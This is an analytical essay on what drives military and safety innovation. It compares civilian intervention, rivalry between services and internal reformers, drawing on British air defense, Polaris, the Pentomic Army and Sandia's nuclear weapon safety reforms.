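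London's air defense system began with a failure on June 13, 1917, when German Gotha bombers raided the city in daylight, killing 162 people and injuring 432. After a public outcry, the War Cabinet appointed a committee of two, Prime Minister David Lloyd George and the South African general Jan Smuts. Within eight days they recommended a single command for all of London's fighters and guns. Major General E. B. Ashmore was in command by the end of July. He put a belt of guns twenty-five miles east of the city with fighters behind it, and improved the telephone lines between ground observers and his operations room. The defenders turned back two raids in August, and the Germans switched to attacking at night. After losing six bombers on May 19, 1918, they gave up the night raids as well.

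Failure and outside pressure came together in 1917, so it is impossible to tell from this episode which mattered more. The politicians acted very fast, but they prepared to bomb as well as to defend Britain against bombing. Smuts expected the bombing of cities and factories to become a main way of waging war, and on his advice the Cabinet created an independent air force to carry it out. The civilians who organized the air defenses thus helped to establish the faith in bombing that later civilians had to overrule.

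After the First World War, the British government let its air defenses decline. By 1922 only twenty-four aircraft were available for home defense, and London had no anti-aircraft guns or searchlights. Then politicians became alarmed about France, whose 600 bombers could supposedly drop as many bombs on London in a day as had fallen on it in the whole war. They approved a home defense force of twenty-three squadrons in 1922 and raised it to fifty-two in 1923.

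RAF and army officers based the plan for this force on Ashmore's system. They calculated that fighters starting from the ground would take so long to climb to 14,000 feet that they could not meet the bombers until thirty-five miles inland. Hugh Trenchard, the head of the RAF, wanted most of the money for bombers and compared a purely defensive air force to a football team that only guards its goal. He proposed only thirteen fighter squadrons, but his senior commanders argued for fourteen to twenty, and he settled on seventeen.

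| Date | Plan or force | Bomber squadrons | Fighter squadrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Joint plan by the Air Ministry and War Office | 14 | 9 |
| July 1923 | Trenchard's first proposal | 39 | 13 |
| July 1923 | Trenchard's decision after hearing his commanders | 35 | 17 |
| Early 1934 | Squadrons in existence | 28 | 13 |
| 1934 | Cabinet's expansion plan | 41 | 28 |

The RAF tested the system in regular exercises. The defenders intercepted half of the raids in 1927, and only nine of fifty-seven daylight raids evaded them in 1928. In 1931 they intercepted 83 percent of daylight raids on London and 46 percent of night raids. The politician Stanley Baldwin told the country in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Alexander remarks that it would have been more accurate to say that some bombers would get through.

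These are peacetime results from the RAF's own reports, and the bombers did better when they could hide in cloud. They still show that the RAF had a working system years before the civilians in Posen's account intervened. But the system depended on human observers, and by 1933 bombers were becoming too fast for them to give enough warning. The RAF tried using 200-foot acoustic mirrors to pick up the sound of engines, with limited success.

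Posen describes a sequence in which a threat grows, a service resists change and civilians order it. The best evidence for this comes from Alexander's own article, in its account of 1934. Germany had left the League of Nations, and two senior civil servants wanted twenty-five more squadrons. Sir Edward Ellington, the head of the RAF, refused to add fighters at the expense of bombers. He saw no need for more than the seventeen squadrons in the 1923 plan, because Germany was for the time being a smaller threat than France had been and the line to defend was shorter. The Cabinet overruled him at the urging of Neville Chamberlain, the chancellor. Its expansion scheme added eleven fighter squadrons and only six bomber squadrons to the 1923 plan, although three of the fighter squadrons were for the army's field force.

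Radar is harder to assign to either side. A. P. Rowe, an official in the Air Ministry's research department, went through its files in 1934 and reported that nobody had worked with scientists on early warning. He proposed a committee, which the chemist Henry Tizard chaired. Alexander replies that Tizard had already discussed electrical detection at the RAF's air defense headquarters in October 1934. The committee also met there in February 1935, five days before the first demonstration of radar. Alexander therefore sees the use of scientists as an evolution of the RAF's earlier work. A few months of conversation do not show that the RAF would have found radar without outside scientists. But Rowe worked for the Air Ministry and the RAF welcomed the help, so politicians did not force radar on it either.

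Dowding is a doubtful example of a maverick. He had been the Air Ministry's senior officer for supply and research since 1930, and some of the work credited to him was older, such as tracking friendly fighters by radio, which began in 1928. He did defy a politician in 1940, but he did so to protect the air defenses from civilian intervention, which he was supposed to carry out. Winston Churchill kept asking for more fighters to help France. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Dowding warned that too few would remain to defend Britain, and Churchill eventually had to stop asking.

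The RAF's officers designed the system and kept improving it, while politicians decided how big it would be and twice made it bigger than the service's leaders wanted. Progress also slowed when the danger seemed to recede, after the Locarno treaties of 1925 and before the disarmament conference of 1932. Both facts support a modest version of Posen's claim, but not his view that almost nothing useful existed before 1934.

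The politicians' choice also had a drawback, because Chamberlain paid for the air force by cutting the proposed funds for the Navy by 60 percent and for the Army by half. Alexander thinks that a stronger British army in France would have reduced the risk of the French defeat in 1940, and that without that defeat there would have been no Battle of Britain.

### The French army and its conscripts

The French army prepared for a defensive war, relying on the fortifications of the Maginot Line and on what it called methodical battle, in which commanders closely controlled each step to avoid wasting lives. Posen sees this as the result of civilians leaving an army alone, but Kier (1999), in *Imagining War*, argues that civilians did much to shape it.

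In Kier's explanation, French politicians first shortened conscripts' service, to a year by 1928, because of their ideas about the army's place in society. Many on the left feared that a professional army would threaten the republic. Officers then decided what an army of short-term conscripts could do. They believed that men with so little training could not handle modern equipment or carry out a complicated attack, so they planned to defend. Kier regards this belief as part of the French army's culture, and thinks that officers with other beliefs might have used the same conscripts differently.

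This is a problem for Posen because it suggests that outsiders can unintentionally push an organization into a worse practice, since insiders decide how to respond to the demand. It also casts doubt on the idea that armies naturally prefer to attack. A defender of Posen could plausibly answer that methodical battle offered officers certainty, which they valued even more, but a theory that lets officers choose attack for one reason and defense for another does not predict much.

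Kier's explanation also has weaknesses. Gallo reports the historian Douglas Porch's objection that the officers' low opinion of short-term conscripts may have been correct. France also had fewer people and less industry than Germany and had suffered terrible losses in the First World War, so its generals had other reasons to be cautious. In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, Porch (2000) argues that the defeat happened because France and Britain carried out their doctrines badly, not because of the doctrines themselves. If he is right, the defeat does not show that France had the wrong doctrine, and the mistake that Posen and Kier both explain mattered less than they thought.

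The French case is also not a direct test of civilian intervention, because the politicians wanted a certain kind of army for domestic reasons and did not set out to change how it fought. Still, legislators often affect an organization's practices indirectly. They set a budget, deadline or staffing rule for another purpose, and the people inside the organization work out what they can no longer do.

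### Change without an order

Posen's cases all come from the two decades before the Second World War, which may have been an unusual time because armies were still learning how to use the tanks and aircraft they had first tried out in 1914–18. Gallo therefore studies the US Army and Marine Corps from 1945 to 2001. He finds that civilian intervention was neither necessary nor sufficient for doctrine to change.

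The Army announced five new doctrines in those years, four of them in peacetime. Gallo considers three of them fundamental changes in how the Army meant to fight. One was for nuclear battlefields, and the other two, from 1976 and 1982, were for fighting the Soviet army in Europe. Civilian orders played little part in any of them. The Army's leaders responded mainly to changes in the threat, and sometimes to fears for the Army's future.

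Civilians outside the chain of command contributed ideas to the 1982 AirLand Battle doctrine and to the Marines' doctrine of maneuver warfare. Gallo argues that officers already wanted these changes and used the civilian reformers to strengthen their case. Gallo also reviews Kimberly Zisk's research, which found that Soviet officers reacted to new NATO doctrines without waiting for politicians, although alliances with civilians helped.

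The Army's other two new doctrines were for counterinsurgency in the 1960s and for peacekeeping and similar operations in the 1990s. In both cases the Army did face or expect civilian pressure, but it changed much less than it advertised. In the 1990s it adopted the slogan "Full-Spectrum Operations" to show it was ready for every kind of conflict, but it made only limited changes for irregular war. Gallo sees the new doctrine as a way to keep civilians from interfering. The Army resorted to this paper compliance when outsiders wanted something it did not.

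Gallo lists only four civilian interventions as the most significant in the US military over the past century. Three were laws that changed the military's organization, such as the National Security Act of 1947, which brought the services under a secretary of defense. The fourth, Kennedy's campaign for counterinsurgency, was the only one aimed at doctrine, and it failed. Legislators can see much more easily whether a new department exists or a commander has new powers than whether a battalion trains differently.

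Gallo's evidence shows more convincingly that militaries can change without orders from politicians than that they can change without outside pressure. He argues that officers who sense an intervention coming will act first to shape the change themselves. In that case, the prospect of intervention helped cause the change even though no politician ordered it. The US Navy's submarine safety program raises the same problem, because the Navy began work on it knowing that Congress would hold hearings. Posen himself wrote in 2016, in a passage that Gallo quotes, that militaries can use doctrine to "manage the risk of direct civilian intervention".

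### What survives of Posen's claim

The strong claim that armed forces rarely innovate unless civilians make them is wrong. The RAF built an air defense system in the 1920s under leaders who preferred bombers, and the US Army repeatedly rewrote its doctrine without being ordered to. Nor are a determined politician and a few dissenting officers always enough to force change, as Kennedy discovered.

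A narrower, more defensible claim is that outsiders matter most when an organization already has people who know how to make a change but its leaders would rather spend the money on something else. The RAF in 1934 is the clearest example. It had officers who had worked on air defense for over a decade, so Chamberlain did not have to find a lone genius, and he controlled the budget. The US Army in the 1960s also had some counterinsurgency specialists, but their career prospects were poor and Kennedy could not improve them by himself.

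This narrower claim may apply more strongly to safety than to doctrine. Gallo's officers changed without orders largely because they were watching a dangerous enemy. No enemy gains when a company skips a test or a shipyard leaves a pipe joint uninspected, so the people in charge have less reason of their own to act. Outsiders also have a different task in safety. Michael Meese, another scholar whom Gallo cites, thinks civilian leaders are better at stopping a military innovation than at starting one. Much of safety consists of stopping things, such as a launch or a release, and an outsider can do that without knowing how to build the alternative. Studies of workplace inspections can test far better than the history of military manuals whether such pressure also improves daily work.

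One way to tell whether a change is real or only for show is to see if it lasts after outsiders lose interest. Work on British air defense slowed after 1925, when politicians were less worried about an attack, but the RAF kept holding exercises and designing better fighters. Its officers evidently thought the work was worth doing. The US Army's interest in guerrilla war faded much faster after Kennedy died and the troops left Vietnam.

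## The case that rivalry drives change

Politicians who want to change a military usually depend on its own officers to tell them what is wrong with it. Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist at MIT, and his former student Owen Coté think a second military service competing for the same money can solve this problem. An admiral who fears losing his main mission to the air force has a reason to gamble on something new. Services will take risks "because of insecurity", according to MIT OpenCourseWare. Air force generals also have a reason to tell politicians about the navy's weaknesses.

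The Wilson Quarterly's *Let 'Em Fight* reports the second half from Sapolsky's 1996 article. He expected the Air Force and the Army to reveal "what the Navy will not tell us about its vulnerabilities". He also thought that politicians struggle to overrule generals and admirals who all agree, and do better when at least one service supports them. Rivalry between services avoids the problem of protecting Posen's mavericks, because a navy has no say over an air force general's promotion. Haelig's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* (2017) gives a similar reason why some scholars expect more from competition between services than within one. The services have roughly equal influence, so there are fewer obstacles to an open contest.

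Sapolsky therefore disliked the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which pressed the American military services to plan together. The services had opposed the law, but he thought they came to value "jointness" because it protected them from civilians who might play them off against one another.

### Polaris

The theory's best case is Polaris, the Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile. In 1949 the Navy fought the Air Force in public over whether the country should buy a giant aircraft carrier or more B-36 bombers. The historian Herman Wolk writes that the real struggle was over each service's role. The Navy lost its carrier. President Eisenhower then built his defense policy on the threat of nuclear retaliation, which the Air Force's bombers would mostly carry out. According to the Naval Submarine League, the services' 1948 agreement on their roles gave the Navy no part in long-range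 missiles.

In 1955 a committee of civilian experts advised Eisenhower to develop a missile with a range of 1,500 nautical miles, for use on land or at sea. The Navy asked to join the Air Force's missile program. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Air Force discouraged the Navy because a missile for ships would need too many changes. The Army was more welcoming, so the Navy joined its Jupiter project instead. Two Navy bureaus competed to run the work, and in November 1955 the Secretary of the Navy created a Special Projects Office for it.

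Jupiter was bulky and burned liquid fuel, which is dangerous to handle on a submarine. By early 1957 the Navy had dropped it for Polaris, a smaller solid-fuel missile of its own. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, told Time he wanted a missile "with salt water in its veins". He put Rear Admiral William Raborn in charge, with a staff of 45 and $37 million to start. Time's *Rise of Polaris* quotes Burke calling Raborn "the only man in the Navy who has a blank check". Raborn's first target date was 1963, but a submarine carrying sixteen Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960.

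The Navy also changed its ideas about nuclear war. Burke argued that a few submarines the Soviet Union could not find would be enough to deter an attack, while large numbers of land-based missiles would only give the Soviets targets. The National Security Archive, which has published many of the Navy's papers on the subject, also notes the claim that such a force would relieve the pressure to keep missiles on a "hair-trigger". A president who knew that his missiles would survive an attack would not have to fire them at the first warning. Here rivalry led a service to offer a force that was safer as well as more powerful.

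Rivalry also gave civilians information. Navy officers described the Air Force's Atlas missile as highly vulnerable and slow to launch, and recommended canceling some of its planned sites. Late in 1960, Admiral Burke met the President's naval aide, Captain Aurand, to discuss the plan for nuclear war. In the Office of the Historian's *Record of Meeting Between Burke and Aurand*, Aurand describes Eisenhower's dismay at the number of targets. Burke lends him a summary that Burke had largely written himself and suggests showing the President some of the Navy's material. Burke was a useful informant because the Strategic Air Command was secretive, and he knew its war plans and disliked them.

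Coté (1996), in *The politics of innovative military doctrine*, tests the theory by comparing Polaris with Trident II, a later Navy missile. Both times, national leaders feared that a Soviet attack could destroy the Air Force's land-based weapons. In the 1950s the Navy offered Polaris as an alternative to those weapons, and the Air Force responded by making them harder to destroy. By the time of Trident II the services had learned to cooperate, so the Navy presented its missile as an addition to the land-based force, and that force became no safer from attack. Coté concludes that relations between the services explain the difference better than civilian intervention or bargaining inside the Navy.

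Two cases decades apart can't rule out other explanations, and Coté himself finds the link somewhat weaker for Trident II. Civilians were also involved in Polaris from the start, since a civilian committee gave the Navy its opportunity and Congress funded it. Coté accepts that civilians matter, and argues that they can deliberately encourage rivalry to get new doctrine. This requires much less of them than Posen's theory does, because they only have to choose between the Navy's offer and the Air Force's, without knowing what the Navy should build.

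Having rivals to choose between may mean paying for the same work twice. Time's *The Big Miss in Missiles* describes how the Army kept developing Jupiter after the Secretary of Defense had limited its ground-to-ground missiles to a range of 200 miles, while the Air Force developed Thor, a missile of the same type.

### Copying without failing first

Organizations also change by *emulation*, copying a respected peer without having failed themselves. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, whom Kuo quotes, expected competing states to imitate "the country of greatest capability and ingenuity". Overy (2024), in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, says that trying to catch up with rivals has been central to military affairs for millennia. In 1885, Chile hired a German officer, Emil Körner, to retrain its army on German lines. It had recently beaten Peru and Bolivia, so it wasn't responding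 to a defeat, though it may have feared another war.

One problem with copying is that a visitor can see a peer's rules and equipment more easily than the habits that make them work. Chile's army adopted German-style helmets as well as training. In safety, the habits may matter most. NASA and the Navy began a joint study of the Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, in 2002 and had a first report by December. In February 2003, NASA lost its second shuttle, *Columbia*. A few months were too short for a fair trial, but NASA had plainly not yet copied the part of SUBSAFE it needed.

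### The Pentomic Army

Insecurity can also lead a military service to adopt a bad idea. The US Army lost more than the Navy under Eisenhower's strategy. In 1953 the Army spent slightly more than the Air Force, but within two years the Air Force was spending nearly twice as much as the Army. The Army shrank from 1.5 million soldiers at the end of the Korean War to 859,000 in 1961. Army general Lyman Lemnitzer said in 1955 that the service's "very survival" was at stake.

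Bacevich (1986), in *The US Army Between Korea and Vietnam*, describes how the Army's leaders tried to make it look as modern as the Air Force. In fiscal 1957 they put more than 43 percent of its research and development money into missiles and nuclear weapons, and 4.5 percent into new vehicles. They also reorganized its divisions for atomic war. Each "Pentomic" division had five battle groups of five companies each. The units would spread out so that one nuclear blast could not destroy too many of them. The airborne version had 11,486 soldiers, down from more than 17,000.

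In 1955 the Army set out to show reporters in Nevada that soldiers could attack straight after a nuclear explosion. Tanks and other armored vehicles waited about two miles from a 30-kiloton bomb and began to advance eight minutes after it went off. The reporters were impressed, but the Army's own classified report called the exercise "an unrealistic maneuver". Crews had taken days to position the vehicles. For half an hour before the explosion, the crews sat sealed inside with the engines off, unable to see, move or shoot. Radiation then forced them to turn away from their objective. According to the report on a later test, the first priority was "demonstrating the Army at its best" and the second was finding out what worked.

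The new divisions were hard to command and could not supply themselves through a long fight. A division commander might have to direct sixteen separate units. Most officers avoided criticizing the design too openly while the generals responsible for it were still serving. Years later one general called it "a mess", and another dismissed it as a way of saying that the Army had "moved into this nuclear age". The Army abandoned the design soon after Kennedy took office in 1961.

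Bacevich's history supports Sapolsky on one point. Fear for their service made Army officers excellent critics of the Air Force's strategy. They warned that once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities too, the threat of all-out nuclear war would no longer stop smaller attacks. Most informed people came to agree, but Eisenhower did not, which shows that a rival's information only helps if the person in charge will listen. The same officers were far less critical of the battlefield nuclear weapons they hoped would save the Army, so civilians could learn much less from them about the Army's own mistakes.

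### Innovation that does harm

Sapolsky thought the best spur to good defense planning was "a very tight budget and a few smart rivals". Kuo (2022), in *Dangerous Changes*, gives a reason to doubt that a tight budget helps. He argues that innovation is most likely to weaken a military when its commitments exceed its resources. Its leaders then abandon methods that work before they have good evidence for the new ones. A rival service that competes for the budget can help cause such a shortage.

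Kuo takes the British army between the world wars as his main case. The army had to police the empire when it was at its largest, but within two years of the armistice the government had cut it from 3.5 million men to 350,000. In the mid-1920s almost all the real cuts in defense spending came from the army, and in the 1930s the air force and navy got most of the money for rearmament. Tank enthusiasts said that fast formations almost entirely of tanks could win a European war and put down a colonial revolt, with fewer men and less money.

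The British army tested the idea and got discouraging results. In 1927 an infantry division beat the experimental tank force to its objective by marching overnight. A similar exercise the next year ended in stalemate. In 1934 a larger mechanized force lost to an infantry division that used mines and anti-tank guns to block its retreat, and tank officers blamed the force's commander. At the start of the Second World War the British armored division had only one infantry battalion, though four later became standard. In North Africa in 1941 and 1942 the British began almost every battle with more tanks, artillery and infantry than the enemy, but performed poorly against a German army that had trained its tanks, infantry and guns to fight together.

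Rivalry was only part of the British army's trouble, since the government wanted to save money anyway and the Germans had better anti-tank guns. But the case suggests why insecurity served the US Navy better. A threatened organization probably needs enough money to find out whether its new idea is wrong. Raborn could pay to solve the problems his engineers found. In Britain, a single experimental medium tank could cost more than the army's whole annual budget for tank experiments, so enthusiasts could always blame a bad result on poor equipment.

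### When rivalry would improve safety

Rivalry encourages organizations to improve what their funders and customers can see. The Army spent heavily on missiles, which Congress and the public liked, while its ordinary equipment aged. Safety, like ordinary equipment, is often hard to see. Car buyers can compare crash-test ratings, but an airline passenger can't tell how carefully a mechanic inspected the engine.

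In this example with invented numbers, two firms share a market worth 100 and split it evenly if they behave alike. Each can test its product thoroughly, which costs 10, or rush it out, with an expected accident loss of 20. If one firm tests and the other rushes, customers worth 20 switch to the firm they prefer. The table gives Firm A's profit first and Firm B's second.

| Firm A and Firm B | Customers see only speed | Customers see safety and reward it |
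|---|---|---|
| Both test | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |
| A tests, B rushes | 20, 50 | 60, 10 |
| A rushes, B tests | 50, 20 | 10, 60 |
| Both rush | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |

When customers see only speed, each firm earns more by rushing, whatever the other does. A firm that rushes earns 50 instead of 40 if its rival tests, and 30 instead of 20 if its rival also rushes. Both therefore rush and earn 30, although each would earn 40 if both tested. When customers see safety and reward it, testing always earns more, so both firms test. Without any competition for customers, each firm would keep its 50 and would still test, because an accident costs it more than the tests do. Competition on speed therefore makes these firms less careful than they would be with no rival.

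In general, a firm tests when *m* + *a* is greater than *c*. Here *c* is the cost of testing, *a* is the expected accident loss that testing avoids, and *m* is the business the firm wins by testing, which is negative if customers reward speed. In the first column of the table, −20 + 20 is less than 10, so both firms rush. If accidents mostly hurt outsiders who can't make the firm pay, *a* is close to zero, and only customers or funders who value safety can make testing worthwhile.

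Those customers must also be able to tell real safety from a show of it, which the reporters in Nevada could not. If a staged demonstration cost 2 and won as much business as thorough testing, a firm would choose the demonstration whenever its own expected accident loss was below 8.

A competitor's engineers could help because they can spot faults that customers would miss. Similarly, the Navy told civilians how easily an attack could destroy the Air Force's missiles. But a firm has little reason to expose a dangerous shortcut it also takes. If every firm in an industry takes the same shortcut, they may all prefer to keep quiet, just as the American services found that agreeing with each other protected them from civilians.

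## The case that reformers inside drive change

The people who know most about a dangerous shortcut usually work for the organization that takes it. In Posen's theory such people are mavericks who need a politician's help to get anything done. Rosen doubted that this helps them much, because military officers distrust a colleague who owes his influence to outsiders. He credited change to senior officers whom their service already respected.

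### Rosen's theory

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* summarizes the 1988 essay in which Rosen set out his theory. In this theory, reformers have to win struggles over ideas, power and technology, and a good idea by itself does not count as innovation.

The struggle over ideas starts when senior officers decide that the next war will differ from the last and work out a new way to win it. They then have to turn the idea into tasks that units can practice, such as launching dozens of aircraft from a ship in quick succession. Otherwise nobody can train for it or tell who is good at it.

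The struggle over power is mostly about promotion. Ambitious young officers will avoid the new tasks if mastering them leads to what Rosen calls "a dead-end speciality". Reformers therefore create a path to the highest ranks for officers who specialize in these tasks, and those officers later choose their own successors. This takes about as long as a career, so Rosen expects a major innovation to take a generation. He considers the innovation complete only when the new way of fighting has become ordinary doctrine.

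The theory is clearer about how fast change happens than about which reformers will succeed. Congress can buy a ship in a few years, but it must wait twenty for an admiral with that much experience of using one. Success is harder to explain because a historian who knows that a reformer won can always find signs that his colleagues respected him. It therefore helps to compare services that had the same technology but offered different careers.

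### Moffett and the aircraft carrier

Rear Admiral William Moffett became the first chief of the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921. He had commanded a battleship, and the Navy's pilots at first objected to his appointment. They changed their minds when they saw how well he explained the carrier's role to other admirals and fought for their support.

Officers at the Naval War College were already playing war games with imaginary carriers. The games suggested that a carrier's strength depended on how many aircraft it could launch at once. Joseph Reeves, who took command of the battle fleet's aircraft in 1925, made the crew of the Navy's first carrier practice faster launches and landings and raised the number of aircraft aboard from 14 to 42.

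Few pilots were senior enough to command a ship, so Moffett encouraged older officers to learn to fly. One of them was Ernest King, who qualified in 1927 at forty-eight and led the Navy in the Second World War. Rosen counts 24 years from 1919, when the Navy's General Board first considered naval aviation, to 1943, when the Pacific Fleet issued a common doctrine for its carriers. He argues that the new ideas "would have been futile" if Moffett had not won the struggle for power.

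Moffett also had help from outside. In 1926 Congress passed a law that reserved the command of carriers for officers with aviation training, so the career path at the center of Rosen's theory rested partly on a statute. The Army airman Billy Mitchell was also campaigning for a single air force that would have taken over the Navy's aircraft, which gave admirals a reason to support their own aviation branch. In December 1941 the Japanese put most of the Pacific Fleet's battleships out of action at Pearl Harbor, and the Navy had to rely on its carriers.

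The British experience suggests that officers' careers still made a difference. The Royal Navy had carriers before the Americans did, but the Royal Air Force controlled the aircraft on them from 1918 until the late 1930s. The British navy therefore had few senior officers who had built their careers in aviation, and by 1939 its carrier aviation had fallen behind. This was also partly because Britain had more commitments to pay for and its navy expected to fight closer to land. But the Americans had such officers ready to take over the fleet after Pearl Harbor, and could not have trained them quickly after the attack.

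### When small improvements get in the way

Rosen's reformers work from the top, while many improvements start with people who need to solve a problem immediately. Sergio Catignani, whom Griffin cites, interviewed British soldiers about how they learned during the war in Afghanistan. Units preparing to deploy got informal advice from those already there, so they arrived better prepared. But the army as a whole did not rethink how to fight guerrillas. Catignani thinks this was partly because units that coped well gave their superiors less reason to question the approach. Small fixes had much the same effect on the safety of American nuclear weapons.

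### Three accidents with hydrogen bombs

Sandia National Laboratories designs the electrical parts of American nuclear weapons, and the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories design the nuclear explosives. All three worked for civilian agencies, first the Atomic Energy Commission and later the Department of Energy, but the armed forces kept the finished weapons and decided how to handle them. The laboratories, the armed forces and their parent departments shared responsibility for safety, so it makes sense to treat them as one organization, with Congress and the press outside it.

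In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its crew and dropping two hydrogen bombs. The physicist Sidney Drell later wrote that a single switch had prevented a full nuclear explosion by staying in its "off" position. According to Charlie Burks, a Sandia engineer, switches of this kind had moved by accident about 30 times on other weapons.

In January 1966 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft while refueling over Palomares, Spain. Seven of the eleven men aboard the two planes died, and two of the bombs scattered plutonium when they hit the ground. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, and all four of its bombs scattered plutonium. A nuclear bomb uses ordinary explosive to squeeze its plutonium, and the explosive must go off at several points at once to produce a nuclear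 blast. In both accidents the explosive went off unevenly, which spread the plutonium without a nuclear explosion.

The Air Force had kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air, ready for war. It cut back these flights after Palomares and ended them after Thule, which is the best evidence in the case that failure drives change. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) attributes the cutback partly to the expense of the flights and to missiles, which had taken over the most urgent targets. The Air Force was therefore giving up less than it would have a few years earlier.

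### The 1968 criteria

The military's requirements allowed a one-in-a-million chance that a weapon would go off by accident, but they did not specify whether this meant per year, per weapon or per accident. Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, saw how bad this could look. If *N* is the number of weapons and *p* the chance that any one of them explodes by accident during its lifetime, then the expected number of accidental explosions is *Np*. For 10,000 weapons and a chance of one in a million each,

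*Np* = 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100.

Walske thought that no official could accept a one-in-a-hundred risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. In March 1968 he set a limit of one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, which lowered the total risk for 10,000 weapons to one in 100,000. He set a separate limit of one in a million for each weapon involved in an accident such as a fire or crash.

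According to Stevens, Walske began discussing these criteria with Sandia's engineers in 1967, before the Thule accident, although they followed it by less than two months. Palomares and his own calculations may have influenced him. He also expected the new limits to add nothing to the time or cost of developing a weapon, which must have made them easier to accept. They applied only to future designs, so nobody had to recall the thousands of weapons already in service.

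### Sandia's safety department

Sandia's managers had not welcomed the first call for reform. Tom Brumleve, an engineer at its California site, wrote a memo titled "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", in which he complained that far more people worked on making weapons reliable than on making them safe. A senior manager, Don Cotter, withdrew the memo and told him to back his argument with specific cases. Brumleve rewrote it, but his department manager, Bob Peurifoy, would not approve it for publication.

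Jack Howard, the vice president for weapon development, had the rewritten version circulated to selected reviewers anyway. In February 1968 he convened a management review of nuclear safety, which Stevens believes was Sandia's first, and that summer he put Stevens in charge of a new safety department. Howard had served in the Pentagon and worked on the recovery at Palomares. Brumleve, a junior engineer, had made the argument first, but Howard fits Rosen's description of a reformer much better because he had rank, a budget and a record his colleagues respected.

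Stevens wanted only about six engineers. He distrusted the usual method of estimating risk, in which analysts multiplied many small probabilities and got figures far smaller than any data could support. To test the method, his staff analyzed the wiring of an imaginary electric stove and found too many possible ways for it to fail, even with Sandia's fastest scientific computer. The engineers gave up trying to predict everything that might happen to a weapon in a fire and looked for a few parts whose behavior they could predict from simple physics.

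The engineers also burned and crushed weapon components. Stan Spray, who led this work, found that the plastic around a circuit board could char and conduct electricity, letting current flow between wires that the designer had kept apart. When the team found the problem in a weapon that had just entered production, Sandia had the first units recalled and fuses added.

### How the safety system works

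By mid-1969 Spray's group had the basic idea of what Sandia later called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, or ENDS. It has three principles:

- **Isolation.** Barriers surround the electrical parts that can set off the weapon, so that stray current from outside cannot reach them.
- **Incompatibility.** The only ways through the barriers are switches called strong links, which respond to signals that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. One needs a coded input from the crew, and the other needs the motion of a real flight, such as a particular trajectory or spin.
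- **Inoperability.** A part essential to detonation, called a weak link, fails at a lower temperature than the strong links do. In a growing fire, the weapon should therefore stop working before its barriers give way.

The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of an expert panel, explains how this design could meet Walske's limit. Tests gave engineers confidence that a single strong link would fail to isolate the weapon less than once in a thousand accidents. If two links fail independently, the chance that both fail is at most

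1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

One fire can heat both strong links at the same time, so they may not fail independently. The weak link is there for the extreme conditions in which both might fail together.

ENDS does not stop an accident from scattering plutonium, so the laboratories developed a less sensitive explosive. An impact at about 100 miles an hour could detonate the conventional kind, while the new kind required an impact at about 1,200. But the new explosive had only two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a weapon that used it had to be heavier or less powerful. ENDS was fairly simple and cheap, which helps explain why it spread through the stockpile faster than the new explosive.

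### The Fowler letter

Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. He read the accident reports, which he later said "scared the hell out of me". He had declined to publish Brumleve's memo, but he now required the new safety system in every new design. He also concluded that the older bombs on alert were dangerous, because they sat fully loaded on aircraft that might catch fire.

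He and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, presented this conclusion to Sandia's top managers in February 1974. Stevens describes reactions ranging from indifference to open opposition. The opponents argued that asking for changes would imply that Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would soon replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. Howard, who had founded the safety department, apparently stayed out of the argument.

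In November 1974 Fowler wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission, proposing that over the next decade the government retire or modify seven types of air-delivered weapon and replace four others. Until then, he proposed keeping them on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". Peurifoy recalled that the letter caused an uproar in Washington because officials could no longer say they had not known.

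Cotter, who had recalled Brumleve's memo, was by then the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear weapons. When he and a general from the commission visited Sandia, Spray showed them charred circuit boards, and both men got angry. The Pentagon responded to the letter mostly by asking for more studies. But the demonstration seems to have had some effect, because an officer on Cotter's staff, Richard Brodie, soon arranged to require the less sensitive explosive in the one new bomb then under development. Brodie later joined Peurifoy's campaign.

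Sandia kept giving the briefing for fifteen years. Stevens estimates that about 5,000 people had seen it by 1990, many of them Sandia's own staff. By 1985, about 800 outsiders had seen it, including generals and secretaries of the military departments. If information alone could change an organization, an audience of this size and rank should have been enough.

### New weapons and old ones

The campaign worked for new weapons. The first bomb with ENDS, a version of the B61, entered the stockpile in 1977, according to the House Armed Services Committee's panel, or in 1976, according to Peurifoy. The less sensitive explosive followed in 1979. Peurifoy could insist on the new features because the military could not accept a new weapon without his signature. When the Air Force finally agreed to install coded locks on its bombs, he quietly had Sandia build the unique-signal equipment for ENDS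 into the new cockpit control boxes. The Air Force had little objection to safety devices as long as they did not require changes to its aircraft, extra work for crews or Air Force money.

Even a new weapon could be less safe in use than its design suggested. The F-4 fighter lacked the equipment to send one of the B61 bomb's safety signals, so Sandia had to add a switch that bypassed one of the bomb's two strong links. The Air Force's proposed rules would have left the bypass on for as long as the aircraft stood on alert. Sandia objected in December 1977, pointing out that stray voltages on F-4s had already operated a safety component in one bomb. Officials at the Department of Energy took offense and told Sandia to stop replying to them directly. A review later approved the rules despite the technical objection of Sandia's representative.

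The reformers had far less success with older weapons. In 1979 the Pentagon accepted the goal of improving them but preferred to wait for replacements. It agreed to modify only two types, provided the work did not interfere with making new weapons. Cost was an obstacle, since the White House budget office put the price of modifying the two most common Air Force bombs at $360 million. Work on one of them, the Mark 28, began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out. In 1985 a presidential task group complained that the technical means to improve the stockpile had existed since 1973 and called it "distressing" that the work had not begun until 1984.

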